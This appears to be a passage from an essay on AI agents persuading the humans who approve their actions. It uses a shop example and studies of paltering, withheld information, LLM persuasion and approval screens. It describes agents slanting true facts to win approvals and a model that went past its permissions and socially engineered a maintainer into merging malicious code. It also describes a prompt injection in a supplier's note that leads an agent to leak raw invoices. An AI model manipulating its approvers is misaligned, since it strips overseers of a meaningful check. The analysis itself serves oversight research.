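Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender commits to a scheme in advance and truthfully reports the result. The listener knows the scheme, starts from the same probabilities as the sender and applies Bayes's rule without error. Kamenica and Gentzkow admit that commitment is a strong assumption, but point to settings that come close, such as drug trials, where researchers must submit the design before they gather data. A software agent that handles similar changes in similar ways may also come close. The assumption that the listener knows the scheme is harder to accept here, because few managers will know what an agent's reports tend to leave out.

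They also prove that no other way of arranging the communication would gain the sender more. But the proof assumes a listener who reasons correctly, so 60 isn't a ceiling for real people. If a manager thinks "passed the test" means "safe", the agent could get every change approved by choosing a test that nothing fails.

Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, drop the commitment and replace the perfect reasoner with someone who learns from past rounds how to respond to each message. How well this person is protected depends on how they learn. If they could not have gained much by replacing every instance of one answer with another, the sender's long-run average gain cannot rise noticeably above the classic maximum. A weaker condition is that they could not have done much better overall by using a single fixed response to each message. If the learner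 meets only this condition, a sender who changes strategy over time can sometimes gain significantly more than the classic maximum.

When the only answers are yes and no, these two standards are nearly equivalent, which gives the manager some protection. Suppose the manager approves changes marked "low risk" as long as at least half of the changes marked that way have turned out to be good. Over the first 400 requests, the agent uses the phrase honestly and gets 120 approvals. It then marks every request "low risk", and the manager approves another 300 before the share of good changes falls to half. The agent has now received 420 approvals in 700 requests, which is 60% again.

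This protection requires the manager to find out which approved changes were good. That is difficult when a bad change has a 1 in 20 chance of causing disaster, because most such changes turn out fine.

### Silence as bad news

Kamenica and Gentzkow contrast their model with an older one by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982), in which the sender can say anything without penalty, whatever it knows. Economists call this cheap talk. An agent that always wants approval can't win it from a careful manager through cheap talk. If the phrase "low risk" won approvals, the agent would use it every time. The phrase would then give the manager no information, and the manager would go back to refusing everything. An agent that wants approvals therefore benefits from being believable, so a well-enforced ban on lying could make it more persuasive.

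Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate papers from 1981, studied a sender who cannot lie but can withhold facts. Suppose each change has a safety score from 1 to 5, with all scores equally common. The agent can attach the score to its request or leave it out, but cannot fake it. If the manager assumes that a missing score is an average one, 3, the agent will attach every 4 and 5. The missing scores now average only 2, so the agent gains by attaching the 3s as well, and then the 2s for the same reason. In the end the agent leaves out only the 1s, and a manager who understands this can infer the score of every change.

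If people behaved this way, an approver might need only honest statements and a way to check them. But the argument covers only facts the agent already has. Kamenica and Gentzkow also considered a sender who openly picks a test, sees the result in private and may then withhold it. The outcome is the same as in their main model. Because the manager would be suspicious of a missing result, the agent has to hand over the result of the lenient test, but it doesn't have to run a stricter one.

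People are also less suspicious than the theory requires. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the theory in a simple laboratory game between senders who had private information and receivers who had to act on it. The senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and on average their expectations were accurate. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about undisclosed information unless they got repeated feedback. A VoxEU column concluded that policymakers should help customers understand what it can mean when information is withheld.

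The shop's manager is probably in a worse position than those receivers, because someone in a laboratory game can see that a message is missing. The manager may not know that some changes become irreversible, and so would not notice when an explanation leaves this out.

### Misleading people with the truth

Paltering is psychologists' term for actively using true statements to create a false impression. It differs from lying because the statements are true, and from keeping quiet about something because the speaker works to shape what the other person believes. Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) studied paltering in negotiations in *Artful Paltering*.

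In their face-to-face experiment, 80 students each played the owner of land worth far more to a commercial developer than to a home builder. The buyer, who was secretly working with the researchers, planned a commercial development but ran a firm that built homes. When the seller asked about the plans, the buyer told the truth, lied, or paltered by truthfully saying that the firm had only ever developed residential property.

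Afterwards, 92% of the sellers who heard the truth believed that the buyer planned a commercial development, compared with 8% of those who heard the true but misleading answer and 3% of those who heard the lie. The lowest price sellers would accept averaged $53.6 million after the truth, $46.5 million after the misleading answer, and $45.2 million after the lie. Statistically, the misleading answer worked as well as the lie, even though the sellers had asked the right question.

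Until they learned the buyer's real plans, the sellers also suspected nothing, and their trust in the buyer was about the same in all three groups. Trust then fell sharply among those the buyer had misled, whether by a lie or by a true statement. In a further experiment, people judged paltering more harshly when it was a reply to a direct question.

People seem more comfortable paltering, or misleading with true statements, than lying. Rogers and colleagues asked 550 people to imagine selling a used car that had twice failed to start, and offered them a bonus if it sold. Half could admit the fault or deny it, and 55% of them lied. The other half could admit the fault or say, truthfully, that the car had started without trouble in freezing weather, and 71% of them chose to mislead. They did so even though the true statement gave them a 60% chance of a sale, compared with 80% for the lie. In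 a separate survey of 184 executives, 52% said they paltered in at least some of their negotiations, and 21% said they lied.

One of the five authors, Francesca Gino, has been accused of falsifying data in other papers, which Gino denies. According to Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a public record of who collected the data for this paper, three of the other authors say that Gino helped collect data for the survey of executives but not for the experiments, and the fourth did not know. The experimental results are therefore safer to rely on than the survey results.

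A ban on false statements can reduce how much an AI misleads people. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes an experiment in which a chatbot argued for or against conspiracy theories using only true claims. Compared with earlier experiments, the restriction cut the chatbot's power to increase belief in a conspiracy by about two thirds and left its power to reduce belief roughly unchanged. But the chatbot still increased belief by 8%. It could still stress suggestive facts, leave out context and place true claims side by side so that they implied something false. The restriction probably helps most when the facts are mostly against the persuader. An agent with a real benefit to describe, such as a faster checkout, has much less need to invent anything.

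### Language models as persuaders

Cheng and You (2025) turned Kamenica and Gentzkow's framework into a test in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*. One model argued for a claim on a debatable subject, and another model, the small Llama-3.1-8B, rated its own support for the claim from 1 to 7. The strongest persuader, DeepSeek-R1, moved the rating by an average of 0.23 points with a single message and 1.27 points over three rounds. A persuader the same size as the listener moved it by 0.04 and 0.42 points.

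Cheng and You then used reinforcement learning to train an even smaller model, rewarding it for how far the listener moved towards the claim. Its average gain over three rounds rose from 0.21 to 0.38. It also did better against two listeners it had not trained with, so it had learned more than the quirks of one model. The reward has the same form as one based on approvals, and nobody had to teach the model to mislead. However, the messages were arguments about open questions, so the gains may not have come from selecting facts, and none of the listeners was human.

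A persuader in an ordinary conversation has no way to commit to a scheme beforehand. *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has the persuader describe the scheme in the message itself. In one example, a car seller tells the buyer to assume that the seller will lie about a bad car 80% of the time. The seller then works through the calculation and concludes that buying is the better choice.

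When DeepSeek-V3.1 used such messages and had the relevant probabilities, listening models accepted 98% of its proposals, against 58% for a simple appeal and 56% for one that used standard rhetorical techniques. When the models had to work out the probabilities themselves, listeners accepted 96% of proposals made with a version in everyday language, against 84% for the simple appeal. He and colleagues attribute these results to genuine Bayesian reasoning by the listener. But nothing holds the seller to the announced odds, so the listeners may have reasoned correctly from a premise they had no reason to accept. If people respond the same way, an agent could win more approvals by admitting that it is biased.

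In these experiments, researchers told the models to persuade. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) is closer to the shop example because it gave models an ordinary business aim without telling them how to pursue it. Each of the 160 scenarios supplied six true facts, three for a decision and three against. The model wrote one summary under neutral instructions and another on behalf of an institution that wanted, for example, more people to sign up for a financial product. The study tested 12 model set-ups from the GPT, DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen families.

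Even with a goal to pursue, the models included about 99% of the favourable facts and 98.5% of the unfavourable ones, but they presented them differently. Across all pairs of one favourable and one unfavourable fact, the favourable fact came first about 11 percentage points more often than in the neutral summaries, and the shift was statistically significant for 11 of the 12 set-ups. In all 12, the models described the facts in terms that suited the goal, for example by turning a maximum cost of $8,900 into "just $8,900". Nearly all of these summaries would have passed a check that every fact was present and correct.

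Kamenica and Gentzkow's perfect reasoner would ignore such changes, since the same six facts support the same decision in any order. Their theory therefore leaves out a method of influence that current models use without being asked. The main results cover only the summaries, so they do not show how many of the readers' decisions the changes would affect. Neither larger models nor those that reason before answering were consistently more neutral. The shifts were largest in scenarios about the media, the workplace and finance, and close to zero for most models in scenarios about law. Giannouris and colleagues suggest that models write more cautiously about legal subjects. If so, the same models can pursue a goal without slanting the facts.

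## What a human's approval is worth as a check

Persuasion can also help the approver. Managers sometimes reject good proposals, and an agent that expects this mistake could prevent it by choosing its words well.

### The case for benevolent persuasion

Suppose the shop's agent has improved its database change. It has tested the change on a copy of the system and backed up the day's orders, so the worst likely outcome is now an hour of slow service. Without the change, the checkout will probably fail during next week's sale. The manager lost orders in a botched update last spring, has refused every request about the orders database since, and has two minutes before a meeting. The manager will stop reading and say no if the explanation opens with the risk, but will read on and say yes if the same true facts are reordered to open with the backup.

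Choosing the version of an explanation that gets approved looks like ordinary competence, and here the order of presentation that gets the manager's approval also leaves the manager better informed. If the AI were not allowed to consider the manager's reaction, the shop would lose the sale.

Advice from an AI can improve or worsen people's decisions. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had people choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. The share of people choosing the better fund rose by over 20 percentage points when a chatbot promoted that fund, and fell by almost 30 when the chatbot promoted the worse one.

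The case therefore depends on conditions that were assumed in the story. The change has to be good, and the agent has to know that. The manager has to be refusing out of bias or haste, without a sound reason. The manager would also have to accept the choice of framing if they learned about it, and the agent must be unable to make the same case about as well openly.

### An assistant that shares the human's goals

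The best formal support for withholding information comes from Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*. They model a human and an AI assistant who want exactly the same outcome, though at first only the human knows what it is. The assistant interferes with the human's observations if it takes an action that leaves the human less informed than another action with otherwise identical effects. More information never hurts a rational person who decides alone, but Emmons and colleagues prove that even a perfectly loyal assistant should sometimes interfere, and they find three separate reasons.

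One reason for an assistant to interfere with what a human sees is that it knows something it can't tell them. For example, a programmer wants to install one of ten versions of a software package, and only the assistant knows which versions will work with the rest of the system. If the assistant can only remove entries from the list, it should remove the incompatible ones. This reason disappears if the assistant has no private information or can freely tell the programmer everything it knows. And if the programmer knows the assistant's policy, the shortened list shows them which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues prove that when interference is judged this way, by the assistant's whole policy, there is always an optimal solution that avoids it.

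An assistant may also interfere with what a human sees in order to learn what the human wants. For example, a person choosing between two computers might care a lot about having strong graphics processors and only a little about the brand of the main processor. If neither computer has strong graphics processors, the choice reveals only the minor preference. The assistant can learn the major preference by making one of the computers appear to have them. Most people would call that a trick, even though the assistant does it to serve the person better later. The assistant doesn't need this trick if it and the person can communicate freely in both directions.

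The remaining reason is human error, which comes closest to the hurried manager's situation. Suppose a person must choose between two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7 with equal probability. A long manual states which setting is better and by how much, while a short summary states only which is better. The person picks an option of value *u* with probability proportional to e^*u*, so mistakes are more likely when the options are close in value.

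With the summary, the better setting is worth 4 on average. The person picks it with probability e⁴/(e⁴ + 1), or 98.2%, and gains 3.93 on average. With the manual, the person picks correctly 73.1% of the time when the better setting is worth 1 and 99.9% of the time when it is worth 7, for an average gain of 3.86. The average gain is only about 2% higher with the summary because the manual causes extra mistakes only when little is at stake.

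This last incentive remains even when both sides have the same information. Emmons and colleagues also doubt that it is realistic to ignore the burden of communication, since messages take a person time and effort and the person may misunderstand them. This is a respectable argument for short explanations over the twelve pages.

It is a much weaker argument for letting an agent steer its approver, because the model assumes that the assistant already has the human's goals. An approval step exists largely because nobody can be sure of that. In a simulation with five products, Emmons and colleagues found that the assistant should hide as many as it can when the human chooses almost at random, which in effect makes the choice for them. With a more reliable human, hiding too many makes the outcome worse because it destroys information that only the human had. The shop's manager may have such information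 too. For example, if the company has cancelled next week's sale and nobody has told the agent, a refusal that looks biased is sensible.

### Whether the agent knows better

A well-meaning agent proposes only changes that it rates as good, so it is confident about its bad proposals too. If it has misjudged a change, it will probably also misjudge the human's refusal and attribute it to bias. An agent that intends to persuade only when it knows best will therefore, in practice, persuade whenever it thinks it does.

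People's agreement does little to distinguish the two cases. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyse data with an AI agent and recommend a policy. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The agent made the best honest case it could for that option, and the specialists didn't know it had been chosen at random. They chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

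Both options were defensible, so nobody was persuaded to make a clear error. But honest advocacy produced that much agreement with preferences set by a coin flip. The effect on the final recommendation was smaller (17 percentage points) and could be due to chance (p = 0.069).

According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same experiment, 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. This is a strong reason to let an agent do the work, but it hardly supports letting the agent win arguments about the work, since the analyses improved while the agent was arguing for randomly chosen positions.

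Agents also seek approval for plainly bad actions. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), an overview from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a model that went beyond its permitted actions while trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge. Among other things, it used social engineering (manipulating people to get past security) to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code.

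### Whether the approver would agree afterwards

Sunstein's test of justified betrayal suggests telling the manager later how the agent chose its explanation and asking whether that was all right. The answer means little unless the manager hears everything about that choice, because people who don't know they were steered often remain satisfied.

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people consult an AI advisor about purchases or emotional problems. Some advisors had a hidden instruction to promote an inferior option, and some of those also had established influence tactics. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports, from the published version, that these advisors multiplied the odds of preferring an inferior option by roughly 5 to 8. Even so, 76% to 87% of their users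 called them helpful.

People also don't reliably notice where their reasons came from. In a study by Herdagdelen and colleagues, more than half of the specialists rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's talking points, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent.

Full disclosure may still come too late if the agent has already changed the views the manager uses to judge it. Armstrong discussed a general form of this problem in *Learning and manipulating learning*. For example, an AI might have to learn its goal from which side of a coin is showing. It can look at the coin, or it can first turn the coin to the side that gives it the easier goal. Either way it ends up certain which side is showing, but if it turned the coin first, it has learned nothing about how the coin originally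 landed.

In a sound learning process, the AI can choose whether to find out the answer but can't shift the answer it should expect. Armstrong calls this conservation of expected evidence. By analogy, if an agent can get a yes by rewording its request, the yes partly reflects the wording. A commenter objected that Armstrong's condition is not enough for safety. An AI whose fixed goal is to make its teacher smile meets the condition, because it has no answer left to influence, but it still has a strong reason to manipulate the teacher.

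A manager could avoid some of this by agreeing to the framing beforehand. For example, a manager who knows that last spring's accident has made them jumpy might tell the agent to always put the safeguards first. The agent would then use that order for every proposal, good or bad, even when another order would be more likely to win approval.

### Stating the disagreement openly

The agent in the story could instead have written that the manager had refused the last six changes to this database, that this one was different because the orders were already saved elsewhere, and that the remaining risk was an hour of slow service. That takes perhaps ten seconds to read, and it gives the manager a chance to reply that the sale is off.

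An agent may lose little of its influence by being open about its motives. *Just the Facts* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI argued against conspiracy theories. Telling participants that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken the effect, and their belief still fell by 9.1 points. Greubel and colleagues found that their chatbot was just as influential when it appeared to come from a bank with a disclosed interest in the outcome.

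*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a contrary result. Before a conversation about British policy, some participants saw a card that disclosed the chatbot's intent to persuade them and showed its exact instructions. The card reduced persuasion on all 60 issues in the experiment, by an estimated 2 points or more on each. The results may differ because the card showed people exactly what the chatbot was trying to make them believe, whereas the bank's interest was a general fact about the adviser.

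If an agent wins as many approvals by stating its argument's purpose openly as by hiding its strategy, it doesn't need the hidden strategy. If it wins fewer, the lost approvals come from people who gave the argument less weight once they knew its purpose. Some of them will have been wrong to do so, and a benevolent persuader can fairly count their lost approvals as a real loss. But others will have been right, and the agent is badly placed to tell who they are.

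### The approval step as a filter

The main reply to the case for persuasion is that we should judge a policy of persuasion across all the agent's requests. We learn little about the policy from a single good change, because the agent will also apply it to its bad changes. The figures in the following example are invented.

Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 changes, 950 good and 50 bad. With plain explanations, the manager approves 80% of the good changes and 20% of the bad ones. With persuasive explanations, the manager approves 98% of the good changes and 80% of the bad ones.

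| | Good changes approved | Bad changes approved | Bad share of approved changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain explanations | 760 | 10 | 1.3% |
| Persuasive explanations | 931 | 40 | 4.1% |
| No approval step | 950 | 50 | 5.0% |

With plain explanations, the manager is four times as likely to approve a good change as a bad one (80% against 20%), so an approval is decent evidence of quality. Persuasive explanations reduce that ratio to about 1.2. The manager still reads every request, but the approved changes are nearly as risky as they would be with no manager.

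Persuasion here leads to 171 more good changes, but also 30 more bad ones. Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm a bad change does. Suppose each good change gains the shop 1 unit and each bad one loses it *L* units.

| Cost of a bad change (*L*) | Plain explanations | Persuasive explanations | No approval step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 730 | 811 | 800 |
| 5 | 710 | 731 | 700 |
| 20 | 560 | 131 | −50 |

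The shop does better with persuasion than with plain explanations whenever *L* is below 5.7 (171 divided by 30). But whenever *L* is below 4.75, it would do better with no approval step than with plain explanations. So persuasion helps mostly where bad changes do too little harm to justify asking the manager. Where a bad change is a disaster, which is the usual reason to require approval, persuasion removes most of the value of asking.

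The calculation also assumes that the agent's error rate stays at 5%. Suppose an update makes the agent worse, so that 20% of its proposals are bad. With plain explanations, the manager's approval rate falls from 77% to 68%, which someone might notice. With persuasive ones, it falls only from 97% to 94%, which would be easier to miss, even though the bad share of approved changes rises to 17%.

Persuasive explanations might win less approval for bad changes than these figures suggest, because good changes may be easier to argue for, particularly if the agent is allowed to say only true things. But *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent advantage for the truth when models were free to lie. Bad changes also have more approval to gain, because a careful manager would otherwise approve few of them.

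### How far an AI can move people

In the invented figures, persuasion turns three quarters of the manager's refusals of bad changes into approvals. The largest recent test of AI persuasion gives some idea of whether that is far-fetched. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In its first study, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, talked for about a quarter of an hour, and then rated their agreement again.

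Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours on research, moved people by 8.3 points relative to a conversation about something else. The AI models moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% of those who talked with an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with a human, depending on the group of persuaders. If an agent could turn 48% of the shop manager's refusals into approvals, regardless of whether the refused change was good or bad, 3.3% of approved changes would be bad.

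The models' advantage seems to come from how much information they supply. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a model to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against the AI. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did. People mostly couldn't tell which persuaders made inaccurate claims. A manager reading a dense page of facts from an agent may be in much the same position.

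In a final experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person, and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the models' effect had faded from 12.9 points to 1.9. Such fading would do little to protect the shop, because the agent carries out the change as soon as the manager approves it.

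A field experiment found much less influence in everyday use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Over eight weeks, this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for a single openly persuasive conversation. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues similarly that the persuasive power models show in studies has not appeared in everyday use.

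A manager who must approve an agent's actions lacks that protection, because their job is to read the agent's case, and the agent raises the subject every time it wants to act. The approval step is therefore more like the open conversation than the eight weeks of stray remarks, although the political result suggests that a slight slant may have very little effect.

Neither experiment tested approval of actions. The political questions had no agreed right answer, so nobody could count how often persuasion led people into mistakes, such as approving an action they should have rejected. The participants also had little to lose. A manager who must answer for lost orders may read more sceptically than someone rating a policy, or may have less time to read. People often have views and some knowledge about public policy already, whereas the manager gets most of the facts about the database from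 the agent. Attitudes are also an uncertain guide to behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues note that in their earlier work, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), the effects on attitudes and behaviour could be uncorrelated.

An experiment with doctors is closer to the approver's position, because experts had agreed beforehand which decisions were correct and which were harmful. Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026), in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, had 225 physicians diagnose and treat anonymized cases from their own field with an AI's help. Each physician used the same model under two hidden instructions, one to steer them towards correct options and one towards harmful ones. Harmful decisions rose from 2% with the helpful instruction to 49% with the hostile one, while correct decisions fell from 83%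 to 25%. Clinical experience gave no clear protection. Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision with the hostile AI, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. A model instructed to cause harm is a harsher test than an agent that is unintentionally wrong, but the physicians had expertise that the shop's manager lacks.

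## How explanations change human judgement

The physicians who made harmful decisions were using an AI that had been instructed to mislead them. Most research on AI advice covers the more ordinary case of an AI that has no such instructions but is sometimes wrong. Researchers have mostly wanted to know whether an explanation helps people notice the mistakes.

### Measuring reliance

Overreliance is accepting an AI's proposal or answer when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. Both terms describe what people do, and *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) separates them from trust because people also rely on AI to save time or reduce their workload. For example, the shop's manager could distrust the agent and still approve its changes because the queue is long.

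*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance and found that researchers still do not agree on how to measure it. The traditional method counts how often people's final decisions match wrong advice or depart from right advice. But this method counts people as overreliant even if they would have made the same mistake alone. Researchers in 20 of the 22 experiments therefore had people decide both before and after seeing the AI's advice.

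When people decide twice, researchers can calculate two rates. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were initially wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their own answer when they were initially right and the AI was wrong.

An agent that asks for approval always recommends a yes, so for the shop both rates concern changes the manager was inclined to refuse. Suppose there are 100 such changes, 60 good and 40 bad (the figures are invented). After plain explanations, the manager approves 30 of the good changes and 4 of the bad ones; after persuasive explanations, 54 and 30. Relative AI reliance rises from 50% to 90%, while relative self-reliance falls from 90% to 25%. But the number of right decisions only falls from 66 to 64, so the two kinds of explanation would look about equally good in an experiment that reported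 only accuracy. Accuracy was the most common measure in the review, used in 16 of the 22 experiments.

The experiments also differ from real approvals. Nearly all used novices, often on tasks unrelated to their work. Asking people to decide before they see the advice also makes them think about the problem first, which a busy approver may never do. The experiments may therefore understate how much approvers rely on what the AI tells them.

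### The cost of checking

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. The AI was about as accurate as the people it advised. Many researchers had expected explanations to expose an AI's mistakes.

In *To Trust or to Think*, published the same year, Zana Buçinca and colleagues compared several "cognitive forcing" designs, which tried to make people think for themselves by limiting their access to the AI's recommendation while they made decisions about healthy food. These designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did. But people found them more demanding, and gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. A company that chooses its approval screen by customer satisfaction would probably reject the most effective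 designs.

Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues explained part of the pattern in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). When people solved mazes with an AI's help, explanations reduced overreliance if they made the AI's answer easier to check. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued from earlier experiments in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer.

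Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show with a little algebra why the cost of checking matters so much. A person can accept the AI's answer or put in the effort to work out their own. They gain a reward if the final answer is right and pay a penalty if it is wrong. A rational person who knows all the probabilities accepts the AI's answer whenever

P(AI is right) ≥ P(person is right after working it out) − effort / (reward + penalty).

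Suppose the shop's agent is right about 90% of its changes, and the manager would be right about 95% after a proper check. If the effort of a check is equivalent to a tenth of the combined reward and penalty, the threshold for approving without checking is 85%. The manager should approve without looking, even though looking would produce better decisions. If the agent attaches a log as proof of the backup, and this reduces the effort to a hundredth, the threshold rises to 94% and checking becomes worthwhile. The shop's losses affect this calculation only if the manager bears them, so a manager who never hears about lost orders has little reason to check.

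An explanation can change the manager's behaviour by making the agent's work easier to check or by making the agent seem more likely to be right. If a fluent page of reasons convinces the manager that the agent is right 97% of the time, the manager will approve without opening the log, however easy the log is to read. An explanation that raises the agent's apparent accuracy is therefore more likely to get a doubtful change approved than one that makes the change easier to check.

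Holstein and colleagues tested their account by paying 180 people to identify 30 distorted photographs with an AI's help. People in one group earned a bonus for correctly working out an answer themselves, but only on photographs where the AI was unsure. Overreliance fell and the results improved. Another group could earn a bonus on every photograph, and some of them put earning it ahead of getting the answer right. The most anyone could earn was the same in every group, so people changed their behaviour because of what they were paid for, not how much they could earn.

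### Explanations, sources and evidence

Language models write explanations that read well whether or not the answer is right. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and people ended up agreeing with it in 9 of them. In a second round, the researchers suggested follow-up prompts such as "Explain why your answer may be wrong". People kept their earlier final answer in 44 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19. The sample is small, but the results support the suspicion that an approver's follow-up questions are a weak check when the AI also writes the replies.

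Kim and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment with 308 American adults. Each person answered eight yes-or-no style questions with help from an invented AI called Theta, which was right half the time. Theta's answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither.

| What came with the answer | People who agreed when it was right | People who agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
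| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People often agreed with wrong answers in every condition because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, as Bansal and colleagues had found years earlier with simpler systems. Sources raised agreement with right answers but lowered it with wrong ones. People opened a source only 22% to 28% of the time, and some said that just seeing links made an answer more credible. But if links had only added credibility, they would have raised agreement with wrong answers too, so at least some people must have read the sources and found the mistake.

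When Theta gave a right answer with nothing else, 71% of people wanted to ask a follow-up question. When it added an explanation, only 28% did, and the figure was almost the same when the explained answer was wrong. An approver satisfied by an explanation may never ask the question that would reveal a problem.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One contained the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its population figures work out at about half. People were right more often when they saw these explanations than when they saw wrong but consistent ones. A model that writes more coherently could therefore make its mistakes harder to catch.

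In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues studied explanations for deliberately wrong answers. Each of the 589 participants rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI's verdict on each headline and could then change their rating. Half the participants saw only the verdict, while the others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, an older model. About half of the verdicts were deceptive.

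The 2024 preprint *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* reports that a deceptive verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and an explanation added another 0.32. For true headlines, the verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points and the explanation by a further 0.72. Most of the effect came from the verdict. People who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were not clearly less affected. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were slightly more likely to believe it after a deceptive explanation.

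Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. They suggest that falsehoods may be more novel or emotional. A simpler possibility is that people who start out roughly right have more room to move towards a false belief than towards a true one. If so, the result is weak evidence about deceptive writing itself.

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from putting the evidence one click away. In the study, 208 people checked eight claims, each shown with an AI's verdict, its stated certainty and two evidence documents. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, and another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty. A control group instead saw a sentence that only restated the verdict and certainty. For each claim, participants could use the AI's verdict or say that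 more research was needed.

People used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, and the type of explanation made no significant difference to either. But people who saw a full explanation checked less. In the two groups that saw one, 55% and 57% opened all the evidence, compared with 83% of the control group. They didn't make significantly more mistakes, perhaps because many of them still looked at one of the documents.

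The shop's manager might not do so well, because the shop's agent would choose its own evidence. Warren and colleagues took their documents from an existing fact-checking collection and told participants that the evidence was reasonably reliable. The documents did not name their sources, so participants treated numbers as a sign of a good source. An agent seeking approval can nearly always find a number to include in its explanation.

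### Approving an agent's actions

People can reject an AI's answer to a question and try again, but an agent's action may be harder to undo and may make sense only as part of a longer plan. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people working with an agent on six simulated everyday tasks, including booking a flight, paying a credit card bill and setting an alarm. Some people could edit the plan before the agent began, some could approve or correct each step as it went along, some could do both and some neither.

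The agent worked well when the plan was good and people were involved in carrying it out. But people easily trusted plans that only looked plausible. Letting someone review a plan therefore doesn't ensure that they will find its faults. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models, so its plans probably contained more mistakes, and more obvious ones, than people would see today.

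Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested the approval screen. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send this file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks harmless, so the request gives no sign that sending the file would break the user's rule.

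Eighty volunteers each judged twelve requests, half of them unsafe, on one of four screens. The basic screen gave a short description of the action. The second added the action's exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a full log of what the agent had done. The last contained the same facts as the log, but linked the relevant events and stated their combined effect in a sentence just above the buttons.

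| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Typical decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Instructions and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Same facts, organized by effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

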